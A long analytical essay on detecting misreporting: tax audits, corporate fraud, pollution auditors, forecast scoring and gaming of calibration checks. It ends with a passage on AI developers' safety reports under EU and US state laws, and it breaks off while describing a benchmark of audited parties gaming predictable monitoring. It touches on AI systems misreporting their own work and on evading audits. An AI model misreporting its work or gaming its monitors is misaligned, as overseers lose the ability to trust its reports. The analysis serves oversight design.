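Feinstein chose the values that made the recorded findings most probable. In each year 43 examiners had handled at least 15 of the returns, enough for him to estimate a separate detection rate for each. Some examiners found evasion in about a quarter of their cases and others in more than nine-tenths. The differences remained wide after he allowed for the kinds of taxpayer each had dealt with. On average, examiners detected about 50 cents of every dollar evaded. He estimated total evasion at 1.94 times the detected amount for 1982 and 1.96 times for 1985, with a 90% confidence interval from about 1.6 to 2.4.

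Feinstein estimated all unpaid tax for 1987 at $83.7 billion, and the IRS's own estimate was $84.9 billion. He took this as support for both, since the methods were so different. It is some support, but other results suggest caution about the level. According to the model, senior examiners detected less than their juniors in 1982 (37% against 50%) and much more in 1985 (52% against 34%). He read this as an improvement among senior staff, though such a large reversal in three years could also mean that the estimates are unreliable. In another version, examiners were worse at detecting overstated deductions than unreported income, although deductions leave a paper trail. Feinstein called that result troubling.

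The model has the same difficulty as the two-reviewer example. In effect, it assigns the highest detection rate to the best examiners in the data and measures everyone else against them. That top rate ranged from about 75% to over 90%, depending on the version of the model. Feinstein suggested giving a set of reference cases to examiners known to be outstanding, which would tie the detection rates to something outside the model. Feinstein's IRS conference talk, *Statistical Analysis of Compliance Using the NRP Data* (2004), included a version that used a calibration sample from the agency's random audits.

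#### What the adjustment does to the US tax gap

The *tax gap* is the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay voluntarily and on time. To estimate the part due to underreporting by individuals, the IRS audits a random sample of returns, then uses detection-controlled estimation to add what the examiners missed but a hypothetical best examiner would have found. The table gives the IRS's yearly figures for 2014 to 2016. The last column is the first amount divided by the second, which is the catch rate implied by the adjustment, measured in tax rather than in reports.

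| Source of unpaid tax | Detected | After adjustment | Implied catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All individual underreporting | $145 billion | $278 billion | 52% |
| Sole proprietors | $34 billion | $80 billion | 43% |
| Partnerships, S corporations and similar | $6 billion | $25 billion | 24% |

(S corporations are private companies whose owners pay the tax on the profits.)

Almost half of the total is therefore tax that no examiner found. GAO notes that the figure could be too low, because some evasion may escape every examiner, or too high, because examiners sometimes see evasion where there is none. The Tax Policy Center's *The Tax Gap's Many Shades of Gray* makes the related criticism that the method may magnify findings that taxpayers later get reversed on appeal. The model rates an examiner who makes many doubtful findings as exceptionally good, which raises its estimate of what the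 other examiners missed.

GAO also found that the IRS had made little use of these estimates to improve its audits. The agency had not studied why its examiners miss some misreporting. Its researchers gave no feedback to the division that conducts the audits, whose officials were unfamiliar with the method. The estimates may also become less precise, because the IRS normally needs an examiner to have audited at least 15 returns with the same kind of income, and it has cut its random sample from about 14,000 returns a year to 4,000. The next update of the tax gap was due in the fall of 2025, but Johnson's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* reported in 2026 that it was still delayed. The latest projection, $696 billion for tax year 2022, relies on audits of returns from 2014 to 2016, so it would not reflect any change in examiners' catch rate since then.

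### Falsehoods that every examiner misses

Comparing examiners can't reveal evasion that none of them would find. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025) looked for such evasion among the richest Americans, starting with 105,167 random audits from tax years 2006 to 2013. Examiners found that taxpayers had failed to report 4.0% of their true income overall, but only 0.6% in the top 0.01% of the income distribution. Taken at face value, these figures imply that the richest taxpayers, who have the most complicated finances, failed to report the smallest share of their income.

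Other data contradict this. From 2007 to 2013, the IRS's audits of people it suspected covered about 17% of the top 0.01% each year. They alone turned up unpaid tax equal to at least 1.2% of what the whole group owed, even if everyone the IRS did not audit paid in full. The random audits implied less than 0.05%. (These two figures rank people by reported income, which makes evasion at the top look smaller.)

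Foreign bank accounts provided something close to a test with planted errors. From 2008 the US government pursued people who hid money abroad, and many account holders came forward. Guyton and colleagues identified those who first declared an account in a tax haven between 2009 and 2011, most of whom had probably been evading tax on it. The IRS had randomly selected 187 of them for audit before they came forward. Examiners flagged the undeclared account in fewer than five of these cases, a catch rate of at most about 2%.

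This figure may understate the catch rate. For tax years before 2009, examiners were not specifically checking for foreign accounts. Of the 41 people they audited after they began to check, they again flagged fewer than five, so the catch rate could be as high as 10%. The list would also have excluded anyone exposed by an earlier audit, making examiners look worse than they were. But there would have to be a great many such people for the rate to be near 50%.

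The second gap was private companies, because examiners who audited an owner usually did not check whether the company itself had reported its income correctly. When the IRS audited a random sample of S corporations directly, it found that they had left out about 20% of their net income, five times the rate that audits of the owners had detected for such businesses. Guyton and colleagues estimate that counting hidden accounts and company income would raise the top 1%'s share of all unreported income from 11.4% to somewhere between 20% and 44%. The range is wide because they had to assume how much evasion remained hidden.

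They explain the pattern with an extension of the Allingham-Sandmo model in which a taxpayer can pay a fixed cost to make evasion harder to detect. The same thing could happen to the invented agency. Suppose the review probability is 0.25 and an adviser can reduce the catch rate for a client's misreport from 0.8 to 0.1. This cuts the expected loss from $10,000 to $1,250 for someone with $10,000 to gain and $50,000 to lose, so the service is worth up to $8,750 to them. It is worth up to $875 to someone with a tenth as much at stake. If the adviser charges $3,000, only the larger misreporters will pay, and reviewers will mostly catch the smaller ones.

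Random selection makes the sample representative, but it does not improve the reviews. Guyton and colleagues stress that the failures they found came from the procedures used in those years, not from random auditing itself. The remedy is to review some of the selected reports far more thoroughly than usual, for instance by examining the company's books as well as the owner's, and to see what the usual review would have missed.

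### A sudden increase in scrutiny

Sometimes an outside event does this on a large scale. Arthur Andersen, one of the largest accounting firms in the United States, collapsed after the Enron scandal, and its clients had to find new auditors. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) used the collapse to estimate how much corporate fraud normally stays hidden. They counted a company as a client if Andersen had signed one of its financial reports in 2001. They looked for frauds that began before November 30, 2001 and came to light in a set period afterward.

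During that period the new auditors, regulators, investors and journalists were all watching Andersen's former clients unusually closely. About three times as much fraud came to light in those companies as in others, Dyck says in the University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds*. Let s be the share of companies committing fraud, the same in both groups, and let d₀ and d₁ be the chances of detection under normal and heightened scrutiny. Then

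(s × d₁)/(s × d₀) = 3,

and s cancels out. Even if the heightened scrutiny exposed every fraud, so that d₁ was 1, the normal chance of detection would be only one in three. If it exposed 80% of them, the normal chance would be 27%. For this reason Dyck and colleagues describe their estimate of undetected fraud as a lower bound. They conclude that on average 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud each year, with a 95% confidence interval from 7% to 14%.

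The result holds only if Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. If they had committed fraud twice as often, perhaps because Andersen was lenient, a threefold difference in discoveries would mean that scrutiny had raised the chance of detection by only half. The normal chance could then be as high as two in three. Dyck and colleagues also gave different estimates in a 2014 draft, where they put normal detection at one in four and the share of companies committing fraud at one in seven. The latter figure is just outside the later interval.

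Their figure corresponds to d, the overall chance of being found out, not to an auditor's catch rate. Auditors contributed little to it. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied every reported fraud in large US companies from 1996 to 2004 and concluded that detection relied more on employees, journalists and industry regulators than on investors, auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission. Auditors have better access to a company's books than any journalist, so a lack of evidence probably doesn't fully explain why they contributed so little.

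### Auditors who depend on the firms they audit

Part of the explanation may be that the company chooses and pays its auditor, and an auditor who finds too much may lose the client. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to get yearly pollution audits from auditors they chose and paid themselves. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true emissions were typically higher. The auditors were able to measure pollution well, but their catch rate was low because they did not report what a proper measurement would have shown.

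Duflo and colleagues tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment with 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system and left the rest under the old one. In the new system, a lottery assigned auditors to plants, which had previously chosen their own. A central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee, so plants could no longer use payment to reward favorable reports. Independent agencies repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements (*back-checks*). In the second year, according to 3ie, a body that supports evaluations of development programs, auditors also earned a bonus for accurate reports.

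Auditors under the new system reported more truthfully, and far fewer plants falsely passed as compliant. The plants also reduced their emissions. This matters most for deterrence, because it shows that they responded to a higher catch rate even though the rules and legal limits had stayed the same. The experiment can't show which change caused these results, since the lottery, the central fund and the back-checks were introduced together. An overseer who copied only the cheapest of them could not count on the same result.

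In the United States, public companies still choose and pay their own auditors, and the PCAOB tries to keep those auditors honest by inspecting some of their audits. Its inspectors usually fault an audit because the auditor signed the opinion without enough evidence, which doesn't mean the company's accounts were false. The share of audits they fault is therefore not a miss rate. It isn't an average for all audits either, because the inspectors deliberately choose many of the riskier ones. A Gujarat back-check comes closer to measuring the catch rate because it takes a second reading of the same chimney.

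#### When back-checks are enough

Becker's reasoning also applies to back-checks on reviewers. Suppose a reviewer who is paid $1,000 for a full review can secretly do a $400 review, which catches 40% of falsehoods instead of 80%, and keep the other $600. The agency repeats one review in five, and the repeat always finds the truth. If 5% of reports are false, doing the cheaper review raises the reviewer's chance of being caught missing a falsehood by only 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.4, or 0.004 per review. The penalty for a miss would have to exceed $150,000 to outweigh the $600 gain.

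Planted errors make this much easier. If one in ten of the reports a reviewer receives contains a planted error, cutting corners raises the chance of a known miss by 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.04, and a penalty of $15,000 is enough to deter it. Judging reviewers on a year's results could lower the penalty further, and would be fairer because even a careful reviewer misses one planted error in five. Back-checks worked without planted errors in Gujarat, presumably because most factories were polluting more than their auditors said, so nearly every repeated measurement could expose a false report. Back-checks alone would expose fewer careless reviewers where most reports are true, because those reviewers would usually be right by luck.

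Planted reports test whether reviewers are careful and competent, but not whether they can be corrupted, because there is no real company to offer a bribe or a future job. Only a second review of real reports can catch a reviewer who is protecting a friend.

### What goes wrong with bonuses for findings

An overseer may prefer to pay reviewers for each falsehood they prove. In the inspection game, a $10,000 bonus halved the share of false reports by making reviews more worthwhile. Dyck and colleagues also found that money made people who knew of a fraud significantly more likely to report it. But a reviewer's bonus has several bad effects that the simple game leaves out.

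If reviews deter misreporting, there are no misreports left to find, and only false alarms earn a bonus. At a false-alarm rate of 0.05, the agency would pay about $125,000 a year in bonuses for condemning honest people. Reviewers could earn still more by lowering their standard of proof. They would also earn more if people kept lying, so they would have little reason to publicize the review rate or to warn anyone.

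A bonus doesn't reliably prevent bribery either. If a reviewer reports a misreporter, the misreporter loses $50,000 and the reviewer gains $10,000. Any secret payment between those amounts would leave both better off than reporting would. A dishonest reviewer could also demand such a payment from an honest reporter by threatening a false accusation.

Bonuses also change which falsehoods reviewers look for. Proving that ten receipts are missing may take an afternoon, while proving that one supplier was invented may take a month. A reviewer paid for each finding will look for missing receipts, as Olken's auditors in Java mostly did without any bonus. Paying reviewers a percentage of the money recovered would direct their attention to larger cases, but it would increase the temptation to exaggerate them.

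Paying reviewers for accuracy is better than paying them for the violations they find. The second-year bonus in Gujarat followed this principle. The agency can reward reviewers for catching planted false reports and clearing planted true ones, and deduct part of the reward for each mistake. This bonus doesn't shrink when reporters become honest, because the agency controls the number of planted reports.

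### Rotation, double review and published miss rates

Rotation gives each reporter a new reviewer every few years. A reviewer who has overlooked something, by mistake or as a favor, then has to expect a successor to open the same records. Reporters also have less time to learn what a particular reviewer never checks. The Andersen case offers some evidence for this, since a forced change of auditor helped bring old frauds to light, although regulators and journalists were also looking harder at the time. But new reviewers know less about the business and may at first miss what their predecessors would have noticed. If the agency assigns reviewers by lottery when it rotates them, it also gets the fair comparisons that Feinstein's method needs.

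Double review is too expensive to use on every report. Two independent reviewers with catch rates of 0.8 and 0.6 would together catch 92% of falsehoods, so the agency could deter misreporting by examining 218 reports instead of 250, but it would pay for 436 reviews. It makes more sense to repeat a small random share of reviews, without telling the second reviewer what the first concluded. If 5% of reports are false, 50 repeated reviews would include only two or three falsehoods, far too few to estimate a catch rate from one year's results. The agency would have to combine several years or add planted false reports. Even a few repeats can discourage reviewers from doing favors, though, as long as every reviewer knows that any file might be reviewed again.

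Publishing the miss rate puts pressure on the agency's managers, who can otherwise point to the number of reviews they completed. But misreporters can use the figure too. If a test shows that the catch rate is 0.6 and not 0.8, reporters who read about it will work out that 250 reviews give a detection probability of only 0.15. The agency should therefore increase its reviews to 334, or improve them, before it publishes the figure. It should publish an overall rate but withhold the rates for each kind of falsehood until it has dealt with the weakest, because people could use them to choose the lies least likely to be caught.

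Someone other than the reviewers and their managers should design the test, because people whose reputations depend on the published catch rate will be tempted to plant falsehoods that are easy to find. If the agency cuts its reviews because of a 0.95 catch rate on easy falsehoods, it would have been better off with no figure.

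## Checking reports that are forecasts

Planted errors and second reviewers work because the report they test is either true or false. Some reports state a probability instead. A company may tell the agency that a machine has a 5% chance of breaking down within a year. If the company believes the chance is 10%, it has misreported. But a breakdown doesn't prove that the company misreported, since one in twenty machines with an honest 5% rating will also break down.

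### Why one forecast proves so little

Suppose the agency condemned every company that reported a 5% chance of breakdown and whose machine then broke down. It would catch 10% of the companies that reported 5% but believed the chance was 10%, and it would condemn 5% of the honest ones. The catch rate minus the false-alarm rate would be only 0.05, but deterring a $10,000 misreport requires at least 0.2, even if the agency reviews every report.

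A long series of forecasts is much more informative. Suppose the agency wants at most a 5% chance of accusing a company whose 5% forecasts are right, and an 80% chance of catching one whose machines really break down 10% of the time. The usual approximation for the number of resolved forecasts it needs is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.842 × √(0.10 × 0.90)) / (0.10 − 0.05)]² ≈ 150,

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal-distribution values for 5% and 80%. Over 150 machines, the honest company expects 7.5 breakdowns and the other one 15. If the agency objects at 13 or more, it wrongly accuses about 4% of honest companies and catches about 75% of the others. (Breakdowns come in whole numbers, so no cutoff gives exactly 5% and 80%.) The difference is now 0.71. If slanting the whole series is worth $10,000, reviewing 28% of such series is enough to deter it.

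The catch rate therefore applies to the whole series of forecasts, not to any one of them. A company with 150 machines produces a usable series in a year, but one with ten machines needs 15 years. Smaller slants take far longer to detect, and telling 5% from 6% takes about 3,100 resolved forecasts. These figures assume that the machines fail independently, which they won't if they share a faulty part.

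Banking supervisors run a test of this kind. A bank with its own risk model forecasts a loss that its actual losses should exceed on only 1% of trading days, and supervisors count the *exceptions*, the days when it loses more. The Basel Committee sets international banking standards, and its *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the error rates for a 250-day test. If supervisors rejected every model with five or more exceptions, they would reject 10.8% of accurate models and accept 43.9% of models that produce exceptions on 2% of days. Raising the cutoff to seven would reduce wrongful rejections to 1.4%, but supervisors would then accept 76.4% of those inaccurate models.

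The committee concluded that no single cutoff works, so it raises the penalty in steps. Supervisors multiply the model's risk figure to set the bank's capital requirement. The multiplier is 1.50 for up to four exceptions, rises from 1.70 to 1.92 between five and nine, and reaches 2.00 at ten. When a bank has five to nine exceptions, the supervisor should invite it to explain itself before the supervisor acts.

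These steps look too small to deter slanting on their own. If trading results follow a normal distribution, a bank that lets its exception rate double to 2% reports a risk about 12% too low. By the committee's probabilities, its average multiplier rises from about 1.53 to 1.66, or 9%. The bank still needs about 4% less capital than if it had reported honestly, and it gets the saving before the penalty.

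### Dated forecasts and selective track records

To test a series of forecasts, a reviewer needs each forecast with its date, exact question and outcome. If the question is vague, the company can say afterward that a two-hour stoppage wasn't a breakdown. The series must also be complete. Suppose a company gave each of 150 machines a 5% chance of breaking down, and 15 of them (10%) did. If it loses the records of eight of those 15, it can show seven breakdowns in 142 forecasts, or 4.9%.

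Flood forecasters can mislead by reporting the floods they predicted correctly and leaving out their false alarms. Aitken, Tippett and colleagues (2026), in *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts*, imagine a group whose model predicted the start of each of the last three large floods to within a day. The model had predicted ten floods in all, and an agency that pays for the forecasts prepares for a flood that never comes. Aitken, Tippett and colleagues propose that forecasters archive their live forecasts, register them or place them in escrow, and that evaluators score forecasts made on a regular schedule rather than only those made just before a known event. A forecaster who later changes the definition of the event, such as the threshold or the region, should report results under both definitions.

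Forecasters should not be able to alter the archive of their forecasts. Ljungqvist, Malloy and Marston (2009), in *Rewriting History*, compared seven downloads of a widely used database of stock analysts' recommendations, made between 2000 and 2007. Between 1.6% and 21.7% of the matched entries differed from one download to the next. Some recommendations had changed, some had appeared or vanished, and some had lost the analyst's name. The changes clustered by factors such as the analyst's reputation and the boldness of the recommendation, so they were not random. Whoever made the changes, an investor who checked an analyst's past record would have got a different answer depending on the year of the download.

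### Scores that reward the honest probability

An overseer can avoid having to prove a slant by paying forecasters according to how their forecasts turn out. A *proper scoring rule* is a formula for doing this under which the honest probability gives the best expected score. The best-known example is the quadratic rule, which goes back to Brier in 1950. Let p be the probability that the forecaster believes, q the one reported, and A the scale of the penalty. The forecaster pays A(1 − q)² if the event happens and Aq² if it doesn't, so the expected penalty is

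A × [p(1 − p) + (q − p)²].

The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when q equals p.

The incentive to report honestly is weak when the misstatement is small. If A is $50,000 and a company believes the chance of a breakdown is 10%, it expects to pay $4,500 if it reports 10% and $4,625 if it reports 5%. Honesty therefore saves it only $125 on average, although a company that reports 5% pays $45,125 if the machine breaks down. The agency can refund the average penalty for honest reporting through a fixed fee, but the fee must not depend on the forecast.

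*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out that all proper scoring rules encourage an expert to report their belief accurately, but some encourage the expert more than others to put effort into research first.

#### Scoring only some forecasts

If the agency scores a random share r of forecasts, the expected penalty is r × A × [p(1 − p) + (q − p)²]. The honest probability is still the best report, but the incentive to give it shrinks in proportion to r. At a review probability of 0.25, the $125 incentive falls to about $31, and the agency would have to raise A to $200,000 to restore it.

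This works only if the choice of forecasts to score depends on neither the forecast nor the outcome. If the agency scored only the machines that broke down, companies would do best to report a 100% chance of breakdown every time. Similarly, *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) describes earlier research showing that when people in public debate look back at forecasts only after a crisis, forecasters who always predict calamity seem more accurate than skilled ones.

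The payment for an unscored forecast must not depend on the forecast either. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) includes a spot-checking scheme that does this by paying a constant amount for unchecked reports. But companies usually benefit from reporting a low risk whether or not anyone scores the forecast.

Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, study this problem using the example of students who report their own scores on a home exam. The teacher can retest some of them in class, but a good student may have a bad day, so a poor retest never proves cheating. Meir and colleagues prove that if retested students get a quadratic score and the others get their claimed grade plus a constant, honesty is best only if the teacher retests everyone.

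They solve the problem by making the average over both cases a proper score. In their simplest scheme, grades run from 0 to 1 and the teacher retests a student who claims t with probability t. Students who are not retested get t + 1/4, and retested students get twice their retest score minus 3/4. A student whose true level is 0.6 then expects 0.61 from claiming 0.6 and 0.57 from claiming 0.8. But if students' levels are spread evenly, the teacher has to retest half of them and inflates grades by about 0.08 on average. Some students also get negative grades.

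### Gaming a calibration check

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time, and so on for every other figure. The test with 150 machines checks calibration at a single figure. Calibration is easier to explain than a quadratic score, but a forecaster can manipulate it.

Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, give an example with events in groups of three. The first is a coin toss, the second never happens and the third always does. An honest forecaster says 50%, 0% and 100%. By chance, slightly more or less than half of the tosses come up heads, which counts as a calibration error. A dishonest forecaster can erase this error. After heads, they say 50% for the event they know won't happen, and after tails, for the one they know will. Exactly half of their 50% forecasts then come true.

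Apart from any savings, random review helps because forecasters who don't know which forecasts will count can't tell which errors need canceling. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that under random selection, honest forecasting comes within a constant factor of the best possible result. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) finds that with random selection, forecasters still gain under one measure by exaggerating their uncertainty.

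Calibrated forecasts can also be useless. If half of a company's machines have a 2% risk of failure and the other half 18%, reporting 10% for every machine is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the company decide which ones to repair. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that under the established measures, a forecaster who always predicts the base rate scores better than one who forecasts honestly. An overseer should use calibration to check for slant and a proper scoring rule to set payments.

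### Why review reduces shading without ending it

Now suppose that the company benefits from a low reported risk, perhaps through cheaper insurance. Let B be its gain per unit of understatement, where one unit is the whole distance from 0 to 1, and let s be p − q, the amount by which it understates the risk. Compared with honesty, it gains B × s and adds r × A × s² to its expected penalty. The net gain, Bs − rAs², is largest when B − 2rAs = 0, so

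s = B/(2rA).

In this example, A is $50,000 and B is only $1,250, or $12.50 for each percentage point. The table shows what a company whose own estimate is 10% will report.

| Review probability | Understatement | Reported risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10 points (the most possible) | 0% |
| 0.25 | 5 points | 5% |
| 0.50 | 2.5 points | 7.5% |
| 1.00 | 1.25 points | 8.75% |

With a quadratic penalty, doubling the review probability halves the shading but never eliminates it, because a small enough understatement always brings a gain larger than its expected penalty. A fixed penalty for a provable lie stops the lie altogether once the detection probability exceeds g/F.

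Replacing the score with a fixed fine doesn't necessarily help. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) models audits of forecasts and assumes that the chance of discovering a misreport grows with its distance from the honest probability. If that chance equals s² and the loss if caught is $50,000, the shading is the same as in the table.

The overseer can also try to cancel the company's gain from shading. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops *compensation rules*, payments that combine with an expert's own interest in a decision to form a proper score. If the agency knows that B is $1,250, it can pay the company $12.50 for each percentage point of risk it reports, and shading disappears. If it estimates B at $1,000 instead, the remaining $250 causes one point of shading at a review probability of 0.25, compared with five points without the payment.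 The drawbacks are that the agency has to pay companies to report danger, and that companies have more reason to hide B than any other figure.

### Questions that resolve late or never

The formula assumes that the penalty arrives while the forecaster cares about it. If the penalty comes after ten years and the company discounts the future by 10% a year, A is worth 39% as much today and the best understatement is 2.6 times as large. A five-point understatement becomes 13 points, so the company with the 10% machine reports zero. If a question never resolves, A is effectively zero. This can happen when someone acts on the forecast. If a company reports a 30% risk and the agency orders a repair, nobody learns how likely the breakdown was.

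Uncertain timing creates another distortion, which Hoga and Lehmann analyze. If an evaluator scores a forecast as soon as the event happens, an impatient forecaster gives extra weight to the cases where it happens early. Let e be the chance that it happens early and h the extra value of an early score. The best report is then

(p + e × h)/(1 + e × h).

If an event has a 30% chance of happening overall and a 20% chance of happening early, and the extra value is 10%, the forecaster reports 31.4%. If the event can be ruled out early but can't happen early, the forecaster reports a number below the overall chance.

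Hoga and Lehmann tested this on Metaculus, a forecasting platform that awards reputation points. They compared 775 questions with a fixed resolution date to 798 about events that could happen at any time before a deadline. In forecasts by 202 active users, events given a 25% chance happened 23.2% of the time on fixed-date questions and 17.1% on the others. After balancing the topics and comparing each user's forecasts across the two types of question, they estimated that an event with a true chance of 30% received an average forecast of 32.9% if its date was fixed and 36.4% if it could happen early.

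Impatience may not explain the whole gap. To move a forecast from 30% to 33.5%, forecasters would have to value an early score about 17% more than a late one, which seems large given that half of the forecasts were for no more than 118 days ahead. People may simply overestimate how soon things will change. Hoga and Lehmann reply that the bias reversed in a limited set of questions that asked whether something would *not* happen. But a general tendency to overestimate change would also cause that reversal if forecasters thought about the event itself.

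Hoga and Lehmann consider four remedies. An overseer can increase late rewards to offset the delay, but must know how impatient each forecaster is. It can correct the forecasts afterward, but only if it knows how much people distort them. It can stop rewarding forecasts, which also removes the reward for accuracy. They prefer the fourth remedy, which is to ask whether the event will happen by a fixed date and pay on that date, even if the event happens sooner. The agency would ask whether the machine will have broken down by January 1 and settle every forecast then. For a risk that may take decades to appear, it could set a series of such dates, though the early ones would give little information about the later years.

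### Telling slant from honest error

Even 150 well-recorded forecasts show only that the figures were too low, and the company may have misjudged its machines. A reviewer can look for deliberate understatement by checking whether the errors grow when understating becomes more profitable.

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, checked banks' risk forecasts using 497 quarterly observations of large banks from 2002 to 2013. Reporting a low risk benefits a bank more when it is short of capital. When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, against an average of 0.54. Accurate forecasts should already include a riskier bank's extra risk, so higher risk alone should not lead to more exceptions. Honest mistakes should not cluster after falls in capital either.

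The financial crisis complicates this argument. Exceptions averaged 0.09 a quarter before 2007 and 1.52 from 2007 to 2009, and a bank that failed to foresee the crisis could have both lost capital and had a bad model. Begley and colleagues allowed for shocks that hit all banks in a quarter, then compared banks on either side of the five-exception line. Banks just above the line had already incurred much of the cost of crossing it, so they had less to lose from further exceptions. In the next quarter, they had almost five times as many exceptions as banks just below the line. The two groups' models seem unlikely to differ that much in quality. This is good evidence of slant across the group, but it can't prove that a particular bank lied in a particular quarter.

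Forecasts can also be checked against other forecasts of the same event. *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* examined syndicates, groups of banks that lend jointly to one borrower. Within a syndicate, banks with less capital reported lower risk. The borrower's actual risk can't explain the difference, because all the banks were lending to the same borrower.

The best evidence against an individual forecaster is usually their working notes. If a company's engineers calculated a 10% risk of breakdown and the company reported 5% without a reason, a reviewer can prove the misreport before any machine breaks down, and a fixed penalty can deter it. Notes can also reveal carelessness. *Washed Out by the Crowd?* (2026), which models how to hold analysts accountable, excludes raw notes and confidence scores because they would themselves reveal how much effort an analyst made.

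A forecaster who expects a reviewer to check the calculations can instead choose a method that favors the result they want. Begley and colleagues found that banks' reported risk followed past market volatility less closely when their capital was low, which suggests that the banks chose assumptions that suited them. The agency should therefore have companies file their method before they run it, and keep every later version with the date and the reason for the change.

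## Reports by AI developers and AI systems

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish reports on how dangerous those models might be, and several laws now require these reports. Models also report on their own work. Someone who asks a model to check a hundred files gets back a summary and may read nothing else. In both cases, the chance of detecting a false report is still r × c, the probability of review times the catch rate. The loss if caught is harder to define for a model, which has no money to pay a fine as a company would.

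### Who can check a developer's safety report

The European Commission has the strongest powers. Under the EU AI Act, it can demand documents and information from providers of general-purpose AI models, and it can evaluate the models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Since August 2026, Article 101 has allowed it to fine these providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Grounds for a fine include supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The Commission's access to documents and models should raise the catch rate, but the act doesn't set how many providers it must examine each year, so nobody can calculate the review probability.

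Most of the act's separate rules for *high-risk* systems, such as those that sort job applicants, don't apply yet. They will require the systems to log events automatically and providers to keep the logs for at least six months. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) notes that Article 72 also requires providers to monitor these systems throughout their lifetime. A provider that keeps logs for only the minimum period will have no logs to show a reviewer who asks about an event from a year earlier.

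Three American states have passed laws on *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable models. The strictest requirements apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires these larger developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and update it every year. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar. The law firm Akerman observes that neither state yet has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own plan. Reviewers can compare a company's conduct with its published plan, but neither law requires anyone to do so.

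New York could still fill that gap. Amendments signed in March 2026 give its Department of Financial Services broad powers to make rules and enforce the act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A new office in the department will receive the developers' reports and could choose to review some of them. Before the amendments passed, the National Law Review described the act as barring developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in the documents it requires, which is very close to the definition of a misreport.

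The American fines are small. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the maximum fine in California at $1 million per violation. In New York the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, both a tenth of what they were before the amendments. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue takes in more than $1 million a day. If it would gain $10 million by leaving a failed safety test out of its report and releasing a model on time, a $1 million fine would not deter it even if detection were certain.

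The European maximum could deter a gain of €10 million. With a fine of €15 million, the threshold would be 0.67, and for a company with a turnover of €10 billion it would be about 0.03. The American laws may deter more than their fines alone would, since several false statements could count as several violations, and a company caught lying about safety might lose customers. But an overseer can't set those losses in advance.

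Illinois instead raises the review probability. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) takes effect on January 1, 2027. From January 1, 2028, large developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, which neither California nor New York requires, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The auditor will presumably have to sample what it examines. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and the fines are the same as New York's.

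The catch rate of these audits is uncertain. LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, a summary of the bill, mentions rules on auditors' access and on reporting, keeping and publishing the results. But the developer hires its own auditor, as polluting plants in Gujarat used to. The audit also tests whether a developer follows its own protocols, so a developer with undemanding protocols could pass easily. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists stronger duties on internal whistleblower reporting as another distinctive feature. These duties may matter more than the audit, given how much corporate fraud employees have exposed and how little auditors have.

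In 2026 leading developers also voluntarily committed to outside auditors and to *embedded evaluators*, independent experts who work inside the company. An embedded evaluator can see records as staff create them, which should raise the catch rate considerably. But a company can narrow or withdraw voluntary access just when it has something to hide, and no authority can fine it for doing so.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Largest fine | What it raises | What it leaves open |
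|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | In force, with fines since August 2026 | 3% of turnover, or €15 million if higher | Catch rate and loss if caught | Review probability |
| California SB 53 | In force | $1 million per violation | Catch rate, slightly, through published plans | Who reviews, and how often |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million | Catch rate, slightly; an office could also review reports | How many reports the office will review |
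| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 1, 2027; audits from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million | Review probability | Catch rate |
| Voluntary commitments | Promises only | None | Both probabilities, if kept | Whether companies keep them |

### Monitoring that a company can predict

Regular reporting allows a company to learn when and how an auditor checks. Burnat and Davidson built a benchmark, a standard set of simulated tests, to see how audit rules hold up against such a company. Over 12 rounds, the company reports a figure between 0 and 1, such as an error rate. The auditor checks some of the rounds and objects if

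|reported − true| > ε + 1.96 × √(m(1 − m)/n),

where m is the reported figure, n is the number of cases behind it and ε is any extra tolerance. The square-root term allows for chance.

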